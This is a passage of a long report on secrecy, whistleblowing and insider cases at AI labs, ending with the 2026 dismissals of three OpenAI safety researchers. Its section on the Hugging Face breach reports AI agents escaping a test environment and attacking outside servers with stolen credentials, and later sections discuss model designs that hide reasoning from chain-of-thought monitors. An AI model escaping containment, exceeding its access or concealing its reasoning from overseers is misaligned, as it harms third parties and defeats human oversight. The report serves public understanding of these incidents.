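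The consent requirement may have deterred more reports than the ban on criticism did. An employee who needs permission to go to a regulator has to tell the employer about the plan, and few people would do that if they suspected the employer of breaking the law.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" as an example, with an exception for certain agreements about information from a lawyer's representation of a client. Because threats count, a company can break the rule without suing anyone or cancelling any equity, so OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken equity back would not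 be a defence. Being a private company would not help OpenAI much either, since the rule applies to any "person". A federal court in New York has rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by writing the rule so broadly, according to the National Law Review.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", as Whistleblower Network News reported. Her statement did not address the complaint's other concerns, which were whether employees still needed consent to speak to federal authorities or had to waive their whistleblower rewards.

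Five senators had meanwhile sent Altman a list of questions on 22 July, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees who raised concerns in public, including the power to keep them out of tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and to provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether it did the same.

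Kwon replied on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The article mentions no promise about tender offers, though the letter may have contained one.

The next day Senator Charles Grassley (2024), who had been pressing federal agencies about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for a decade, also wrote to Altman. He asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. Those records would have shown whether the consent clause had stopped anyone. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how they had ended.

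No SEC finding on the complaint is publicly known, so the whistleblowers' lawyers' claim that the agreements were illegal remains unconfirmed. The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The SEC may have reviewed OpenAI's agreements and found no violation, decided that the changes of May 2024 were enough, or never investigated.

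A finding against OpenAI might not have cost it much. In the first case of this kind, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. Vox put OpenAI's value in May 2024 at about $80 billion, and one departing employee's equity could be worth many times KBR's penalty. Press coverage had already made OpenAI change its exit paperwork before the complaint became public.

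### The "Right to Warn" letter

Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no broken law to report, and the SEC is not set up to judge the danger. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), published on 4 June, made the broader point that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated.

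Thirteen current and former employees signed. Eleven were from OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. One of those two, Neel Nanda, was still there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. It called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

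1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This would rule out the threat about tender offers as well as the cancellation of equity.
2. The company will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
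3. The company will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same three bodies or with the public, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI responded in a statement to Bloomberg that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The statement included no commitment to any of the four principles.

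The fourth principle is the hardest for a lab to accept. An employee usually sees only part of a project and may misjudge a danger that colleagues have already dealt with. Publication cannot be undone, and a competitor or a foreign government can read the warning as easily as the public. If each of a thousand employees may decide what is safe to publish, the judgment of the least cautious one in effect determines what gets published.

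Hilton and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to go to the public. A company could therefore give the signatories much less reason to go to the press by building a good channel. But it can't build all of it alone, because the channel has to reach regulators and an independent organisation able to judge the concern. Someone also has to decide whether the process was "adequate" and whether it has "failed", and if employees decide this themselves, the same objection applies at that later stage.

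The letter leaves a related gap on trade secrets. The third principle makes an exception for them, but the fourth refers only to "confidential information" and does not repeat the exception. Suppose the board has ignored a researcher's warning about an architecture that hides a model's reasoning. The third principle would let the researcher tell the public that the company's monitoring is getting weaker, but not how the architecture works. Under the fourth, the researcher could argue that nobody will believe the warning without some technical detail. The company would almost certainly call that detail a trade secret, and the letter has no rule for deciding who is right.

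William Saunders, one of the signatories, presented the same four principles in Senate testimony in September 2024 and repeated the letter's argument that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient (Saunders, 2024).

### Other labs, and what has changed since

Much less is known about the exit agreements that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta used at the time. In their letter, Hilton and colleagues complained of "broad confidentiality agreements" across the industry, and Nanda's and Ramana Kumar's signatures suggest that the problem was not confined to OpenAI. But a confidentiality agreement is not a ban on criticism, so the letter is weak evidence that other labs banned criticism. Piper noted that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley and that putting vested equity at risk is not, so OpenAI was probably unusual in the penalty it threatened. It is harder to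 tell whether OpenAI was unusual in banning criticism, because a clause that people are forbidden to mention can stay hidden for years. OpenAI's ban came out only when Kokotajlo refused to sign and others leaked documents.

There is some indirect evidence from 2026 that OpenAI dropped the ban. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, described how the three researchers dismissed that autumn were criticising the company publicly within about a week. However, they may have turned down an agreement that contained a ban.

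## Insiders accused of theft and spying at Google, xAI and OpenAI

Labs also have to worry about insiders who want to take their secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets, though the judge later threw out half of the counts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in 2025 over files he allegedly copied before leaving for OpenAI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives met. Neither Li's case nor Alfozan's has reached a verdict.

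### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputers for training AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he moved confidential files to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. The charges therefore concerned the machines that train models, not model weights.

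Reports differ on how much he took. The US Department of Justice cited more than 500 files when it first charged him. Prosecutors raised the number to over 1,000 in 2025, and at the trial they presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. If that is right, less than 1% of the pages contained trade secrets, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the theft could have done.

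According to the March 2024 indictment, Google's investigators first questioned Ding in December 2023 about some recent transfers. He told them he had wanted a record of his own work, and assured them in writing that he had kept nothing confidential. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a company called Zhisuan. It then searched his older records and discovered the files he had moved in 2022 and 2023.

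Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes prosecutors' evidence that Ding hid his roles at two companies from Google. Several months after he began moving files, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer. He was taking part in its investor meetings by about December 2022, and in 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times so that he would seem to be at the office.

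At the 11-day trial, Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors had access to many of the documents, and that nobody had shown he had sold or used them. The jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires proof that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

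Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts in August 2026. He wrote that a rational jury could not have concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding, between May 2022 and April 2023, "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In November 2023 Ding circulated a document promising to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform to suit China's "national conditions", and late that year he applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. The dates probably mattered, because both came after he had moved the files and so were weak evidence of what he knew or intended at the time.

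On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months, which Chhabria thought too little for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. When Chhabria acquitted him of espionage, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

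Ding is appealing his conviction. The State Department has meanwhile imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was an early engineer at xAI and worked on Grok, its main AI model. In a complaint filed in federal court in San Francisco in August 2025, xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok to a personal system shortly before he resigned. xAI said that by then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. It argued that the files could save a competitor a great deal of money on research.

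xAI said it noticed the copying when it reviewed its security logs, some two weeks after Li had resigned. It also said that he admitted taking files, both in a meeting and in a handwritten document, and admitted that he had tried to cover his tracks. A written admission would be strong evidence. But the description of it comes from the company suing him, and people under pressure sometimes agree to wording that goes further than what they did.

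In early September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges issue such orders to prevent damage while both sides gather evidence, so the order was not a finding that he had stolen anything.

Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired Li and other xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of Musk's harassment of the company. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise and refile it. She objected mainly that xAI had described its former employees' actions but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. An engineer might take files to impress a new employer who never asked for them, or to have them for later, and neither would show that the employer had stolen anything.

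No verdict against Li or OpenAI is publicly known, so it remains an allegation that Li took the files and that OpenAI wanted them.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, in July 2025. He had studied at MIT and worked at Meta for five years. He worked in OpenAI's product team, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

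*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a US Department of Justice press release based on the criminal complaint, alleges that OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. The company estimated that someone had put it there on about 28 September. The press release also alleges that executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and that Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend its meetings.

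No camera had filmed anyone installing the recorder, because the room did not have one. Prosecutors built the complaint on several pieces of indirect evidence, which Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) lists:

- Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room at around that time.
- He had asked a workplace software tool which rooms the company's leaders used and where they met outside partners.
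- Someone using an AI chatbot account associated with his wife had asked for help with making and concealing a recorder.
- After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and in early October it filmed Alfozan allegedly checking behind the television.

The footage from early October may show him looking for a recorder that he expected to be there, which would still be damaging. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes it as showing him planting the recorder on 5 October, but OpenAI had already found the recorder five days earlier.

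The complaint does not name the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI held the conversations, and few other employers have that kind of evidence about a suspect's family. OpenAI said in a post on X that it had used its own product to trace the device and identify the employee. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

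#### What prosecutors have added since the arrest

Most of the later evidence has come out in arguments over bail. Prosecutors were trying to persuade a judge that Alfozan was dangerous or likely to flee, so they had reason to present the evidence in the most alarming way. No jury has heard it, and the defence has not yet cross-examined witnesses about it at trial.

In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Many contained discussion of "what may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. His phone held a photograph of a document marked confidential, apparently the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. The Straits Times reported these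 details in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, drawing on the Financial Times, put the recordings at more than 160 hours and said at least one was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

If the company's estimate is right, the recorder that staff found had been in place for only about two days, so it cannot explain all of this. Either someone had been putting it there since early September, or Alfozan recorded the other meetings in another way. Prosecutors said his phone also held pictures of another recording device and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relied on Fortune. Prosecutors treated these pictures as possible preparation for further recording.

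Prosecutors also said he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and had been in touch with the communications minister. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia and told him in a WhatsApp message that the country needed him more than the US did. He replied "100", a common way to agree, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

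Much of this would also be true of an ambitious engineer who planned to go home and work in his country's AI industry. Alfozan had spoken openly about that plan on an Arabic-language podcast, where he also described a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area who would advise companies in Saudi Arabia. The recordings are much harder to explain that way, because recruitment talks don't require cataloguing an employer's private meetings. Prosecutors say he neither attended the meetings nor told anyone at OpenAI that he was recording them.

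#### What the defence answers

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the government had produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. They said he had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone.

The two sides also disagree about Alfozan's travel plans. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. The defence said he had booked his trip before any of this happened and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. It said the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. A one-way ticket bought in advance is as consistent with an open-ended family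 visit as with an escape, though its date, two weeks after the alleged installation, looks bad for him.

Prosecutors compared the flight risk with that in an earlier case. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Another former employee, Ali Alzabarah, faced a similar accusation but left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

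#### The charge and the unproven motive

Despite all this material, prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one crime, interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment of 27 October does not accuse him of trade secret theft or economic espionage. The article's headline calls him an eavesdropper and a perpetrator, although he has not been tried.

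Officials' public statements have gone beyond the charge. In the Justice Department's release, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to protecting American technology from "foreign threats". A few days later, prosecutors wrote in a court filing that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that the conduct was criminal in any case. They are right that the charge doesn't depend on why he recorded the meetings, so a conviction would not show whether he was a spy.

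Alfozan's bail depended on the difference between what he was charged with and what he was suspected of. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail on 19 October, even though the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents. In November Judge Chhabria, who had acquitted Ding of espionage, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody if the government did not disclose evidence for a more serious charge. Prosecutors then said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

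On 24 November Judge Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported his remark that the case did not, for the moment, involve a "spy story". A prosecutor told him at the same hearing that investigators had certainly found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer. Having such material is not the same as stealing it, so this doesn't quite contradict what prosecutors had said a week earlier, but it suggests that they may still bring a heavier charge.

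The next day the government asked a judge to send him back to jail, and KQED reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### The employee who traded on inside information

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets, websites such as Polymarket where people bet on future events. Some bets concern AI companies, for example whether a lab will release a model by a certain date, and an employee who knows the release schedule has an advantage. OpenAI said its rules forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

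OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets, and how it found out is not public. No criminal charge is publicly known. Polymarket keeps its trades on a public ledger, so outsiders can look for suspiciously well-timed bets, but the ledger identifies accounts only by strings of characters, not by their owners' names.

This dismissal fits neither of the usual groups, since the employee was not accused of passing secrets to a rival and nobody has suggested that the bets were a protest or a warning. It may not have been a leak in the ordinary sense, because a person can bet on a secret without telling anyone. But a large enough bet can reveal the secret, because it moves the odds and other traders notice.

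### What the cases share and what does not fit

| Person | What was hidden | Who stood to gain | Who has tested the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | His Chinese companies and his absences from the office | His own start-up; a benefit to the Chinese government was intended, prosecutors said, but the judge found this unproven | A jury and a judge |
| Li | His copying of files, xAI alleges | Li and OpenAI, xAI alleges | A judge, only at early stages |
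| Alfozan | A recorder and his recordings, prosecutors allege | Unproven | Judges deciding on bail |
| Unnamed OpenAI employee | Not public | The employee, according to OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known |

None of the four is reported to have warned anyone about anything. Ding took descriptions of computer systems, which reveal no danger to the public, and offered what he knew to investors. If Alfozan recorded the meetings, he had hours of private remarks by OpenAI's leaders, some of which a journalist or regulator might have wanted, but no one has claimed that he sent them to either. The two men's lawyers argued that the documents were widely available, or that their client was curious. Neither man's lawyers are reported to have argued that he was trying to expose wrongdoing.

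In the Google and xAI cases, and in Alfozan's, investigators also started with concrete evidence, such as a recorder or a log of copied files, that they could trace to a person and show in court. A leak investigation that begins with a news story often has no such evidence at the start.

Outsiders could correct the accusers because they could examine the evidence. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding was a Chinese spy, and the judge decided that they hadn't, while leaving the theft convictions in place. Few people would have questioned the accusation if Google had dismissed him and let it be known. xAI's claims against OpenAI fared badly in court for a similar reason. In both cases the accuser had better evidence of what the employee did than of whom those actions were meant to help.

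Concealment is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks. Alfozan allegedly hid the recorder but put some of his questions to internal company tools, where his employer could read them. Honest critics hide things too, and four people signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously while working at OpenAI. Foreign connections are even weaker evidence. Alfozan's lawyer asked people not to draw conclusions from his nationality, and in Ding's case even business ties to China and an application to a government-backed programme did not prove that he meant to help the Chinese state.

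The Alfozan case became public while OpenAI was defending its dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company reportedly found the recorder on 30 September and dismissed the three on 1 October. No published account links the two events, and OpenAI has not accused the three of spying. The discovery of the recorder cannot have started the investigation into the researchers, because OpenAI had interviewed them about a week before dismissing them. It might have made executives less tolerant of breaches of secrecy, but nobody has offered evidence of that.

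## OpenAI, October 2026: the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Its security staff had questioned them about a leak concerning the design of Astra, its newest model. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. They say they never gave company secrets to anyone outside OpenAI, and that the company dismissed them for pressing it on safety. More is public about this case than about the 2024 dismissals, because all three have told their stories and OpenAI has answered several times. But OpenAI still hasn't described the information it accuses them of mishandling.

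Korbak, Balesni and Wang briefly described their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they posted on 8 October. Korbak had worked at Anthropic on training language models to behave as people want. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for safety risks, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Wang helped lead a programme of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

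All three had spoken out publicly. In posts that thezvi collected, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for it.

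### The Hugging Face breach and the outside inquiry

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Associated Press reported that the agents used stolen credentials and were seeking information they needed for a task. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General later filed against OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days afterwards, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

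OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. METR sent two of its staff and contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the team at first had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. There was so much material that the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. With so little time, the team needed someone inside the company to explain the records, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation.

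OpenAI's managers and its safety staff disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Mint, that Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

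METR's report, published in late August, brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity. Days later, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access to OpenAI.

Korbak's complaints about access could count for or against him. Managers may have resented the complaints and the report that followed. They may also have wondered whether he had made up for the limits on access by telling METR's team more than OpenAI had agreed to share.

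### The dispute over designs that hide a model's reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. Reasoning models write out their steps on an internal scratchpad, which staff read in chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's researchers used these scratchpads to find out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a 2025 paper about this kind of monitoring. Wang was another author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argued that the ability to read a model's reasoning was valuable and that companies could easily lose it. Nobody had designed the scratchpad for safety, so a developer might drop it as soon as another method gave better results. Balesni mainly feared that companies would make their models much better at "thinking inside their heads".

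By the summer of 2026 staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would do this. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that the companies should avoid them, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, asking companies to agree not to build models whose scratchpad people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. He says he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

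OpenAI's leaders did not reject the goal. Pachocki has said publicly that the ability to monitor models is fragile and getting worse, and that he wants to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor. The disagreement was over how much to tell people outside the company while looking for a solution. Competitors can hardly agree to avoid a type of design unless someone describes it, and descriptions of new designs are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets.

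In the open letter, Korbak and his colleagues wrote that he had worked on finding out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. When a news site reported that Astra revealed less of its thinking, investigators were bound to want to speak to him.

### From the news story to the dismissals

The Information published that story on 1 September. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, though he also worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor. To find the source, OpenAI's global security investigations team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees. Nobody has reported how many others were called in or whether any of them lost their jobs.

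The investigators suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about OpenAI's model designs. If Balesni is right that they thought Greenblatt was the leaker, their theory was that an employee told Greenblatt about the design and Greenblatt told The Information. Messages between the employee and Greenblatt could prove the first disclosure, if they contained the secret, but not the second.

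Greenblatt denies the second step, telling the Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that he does not pass confidential information to the press. His denial does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI had told him something they shouldn't have. He had spent days reading OpenAI's internal records for METR, so he may have known things about the company's models that he had not heard from any of the three. Redwood and METR, which has since hired him, both said they take confidentiality seriously.

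The disappearing messages that OpenAI's security staff noticed on some of the three researchers' phones were in Signal chats with Greenblatt. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. If he did, OpenAI already had a record of part of their conversation, but it has not said whether that record contains anything improper.

A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, citing people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three later wrote that they had not told the press, so somebody else had apparently leaked a confidential personnel matter. The leak made the company's accusation public a week before the researchers answered it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI looked for the source of this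 leak. The people who talked may have been friends of the three, but OpenAI's response would still help show whether it investigates all leaks as thoroughly.

### The open letter and OpenAI's answers

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They also argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own work towards an agreement between companies. That is plausible, since such an agreement needs trust between competitors, and a news story about a powerful new technique could tempt rivals to copy it. But someone worried about the technique might also have thought publicity would stop it, so the argument does little to rule them out as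 the source.

Most of the letter was about the future. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, continue letting its researchers talk openly with independent safety groups, and write down how employees may work with those groups. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

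OpenAI explained the dismissals in pieces over about three weeks. *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, included the company's first statement and part of an internal memo. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, added what the company had told Fortune.

| Date | What OpenAI said | Reported by |
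|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The three broke its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information and went outside established procedures. | thezvi, The Straits Times |
| 7 October, memo to staff | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." | The Straits Times |
| 9 October, post on X | It had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. | Financial Express |
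| About 9 October | The three broke its policies more than once, and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. | KJZZ |
| 9 October | It had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of clear violations. | Forlini |
| Late October | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason. The company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. | Mint |

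The claim that the letter did not tell the whole story is true in at least one respect. The three did not mention Signal, disappearing messages or the inspection of their phones, and wrote in general terms that they had kept within the norms of their jobs. A board member who read only the letter would not have learned what OpenAI's investigators probably found most suspicious. OpenAI may have meant only this when it referred to a further breach of trust, or it may have found something worse.

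OpenAI's account also has gaps. Forlini reported that the company did not link the dismissals to the three researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. Korbak says this work was the only reason he was given.

### The accusation against each of them

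#### Korbak and METR

Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR. In his post of 8 October, which The Indian Express reprinted, he adds that he got no details of what he had said or done. In late October he was more precise, telling the Journal that he was accused of interacting with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni also said then that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. He may have left these details out of his short post, or he may have come to understand the charge better later.

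Korbak's main defence is that talking to METR was his job. That answers a complaint about whom he talked to, but not one about the app he used. A company can reasonably insist on keeping a record of what its staff tell outside investigators, especially after an incident that may lead to lawsuits. Korbak also says that disappearing messages are normal in Silicon Valley, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR inquiry while the inquiry was under way.

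There may also have been a good reason to avoid Slack. OpenAI can read its employees' messages there, including those to METR's team, and an inquiry into a company is more independent if staff can talk to the investigators privately. Korbak has not publicly given this as his reason, and OpenAI might object precisely to that privacy. The dispute would be easier to judge if OpenAI and METR had agreed in advance whether private conversations were allowed.

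#### Balesni and outside safety groups

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He says he checked with his managers throughout, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believed senior people supported his work on an agreement between companies.

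His claim that he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt is the most useful one in the dispute, because OpenAI could easily check it. If someone at the company did authorise him, OpenAI would have to show that he went beyond the permission, for example by using Signal or by leaving a secret in the text he sent. OpenAI's published statements do not address this claim.

Balesni apparently relied partly on his own judgment about what counted as secret, as Aschenbrenner had done with his brainstorming document in 2023. An engineer who knows a design well may think a general description of it is harmless even when a competitor could learn from it. Comparing the internal proposal with Greenblatt's copy would show whether this happened. OpenAI presumably has the internal proposal, and Greenblatt may have kept the version he received.

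Balesni invited OpenAI to write to him and his colleagues with any specific concerns. He predicted that it would not, because "our firing was pretextual".

#### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had been given access to help with recruiting, and she says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, when she no longer needed it. She could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with no sign of whom they were meant for, and in September she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked the IT staff again to end the access, and did not share the email's contents.

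OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. This is hard to reconcile with its 1 October statement, which accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing" and handling information. If the access was acceptable, OpenAI must object to something Wang did with the information or to other conduct it has not described.

Wang has not explained everything either. She describes one mistaken click, but says she was accused of accessing the email repeatedly. She might have opened other messages in the mixed inbox without noticing whose they were. OpenAI's mail records could show how often she opened the executive's messages, and her requests to the IT staff, if she made them in writing, could show that she tried to end the access.

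In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", which makes her case more puzzling. One wrong click, reported within minutes, would be such a mistake. So OpenAI either doesn't believe her account, knows of something else, or treated her less forgivingly than it says it treats its staff.

The reported charge against Wang does not concern Greenblatt, METR or The Information, so an inquiry into a news story seems to have ended in her dismissal for something unrelated. This resembles Aschenbrenner's account, in which the investigators found his document only after going through his files.

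### What OpenAI has not made public

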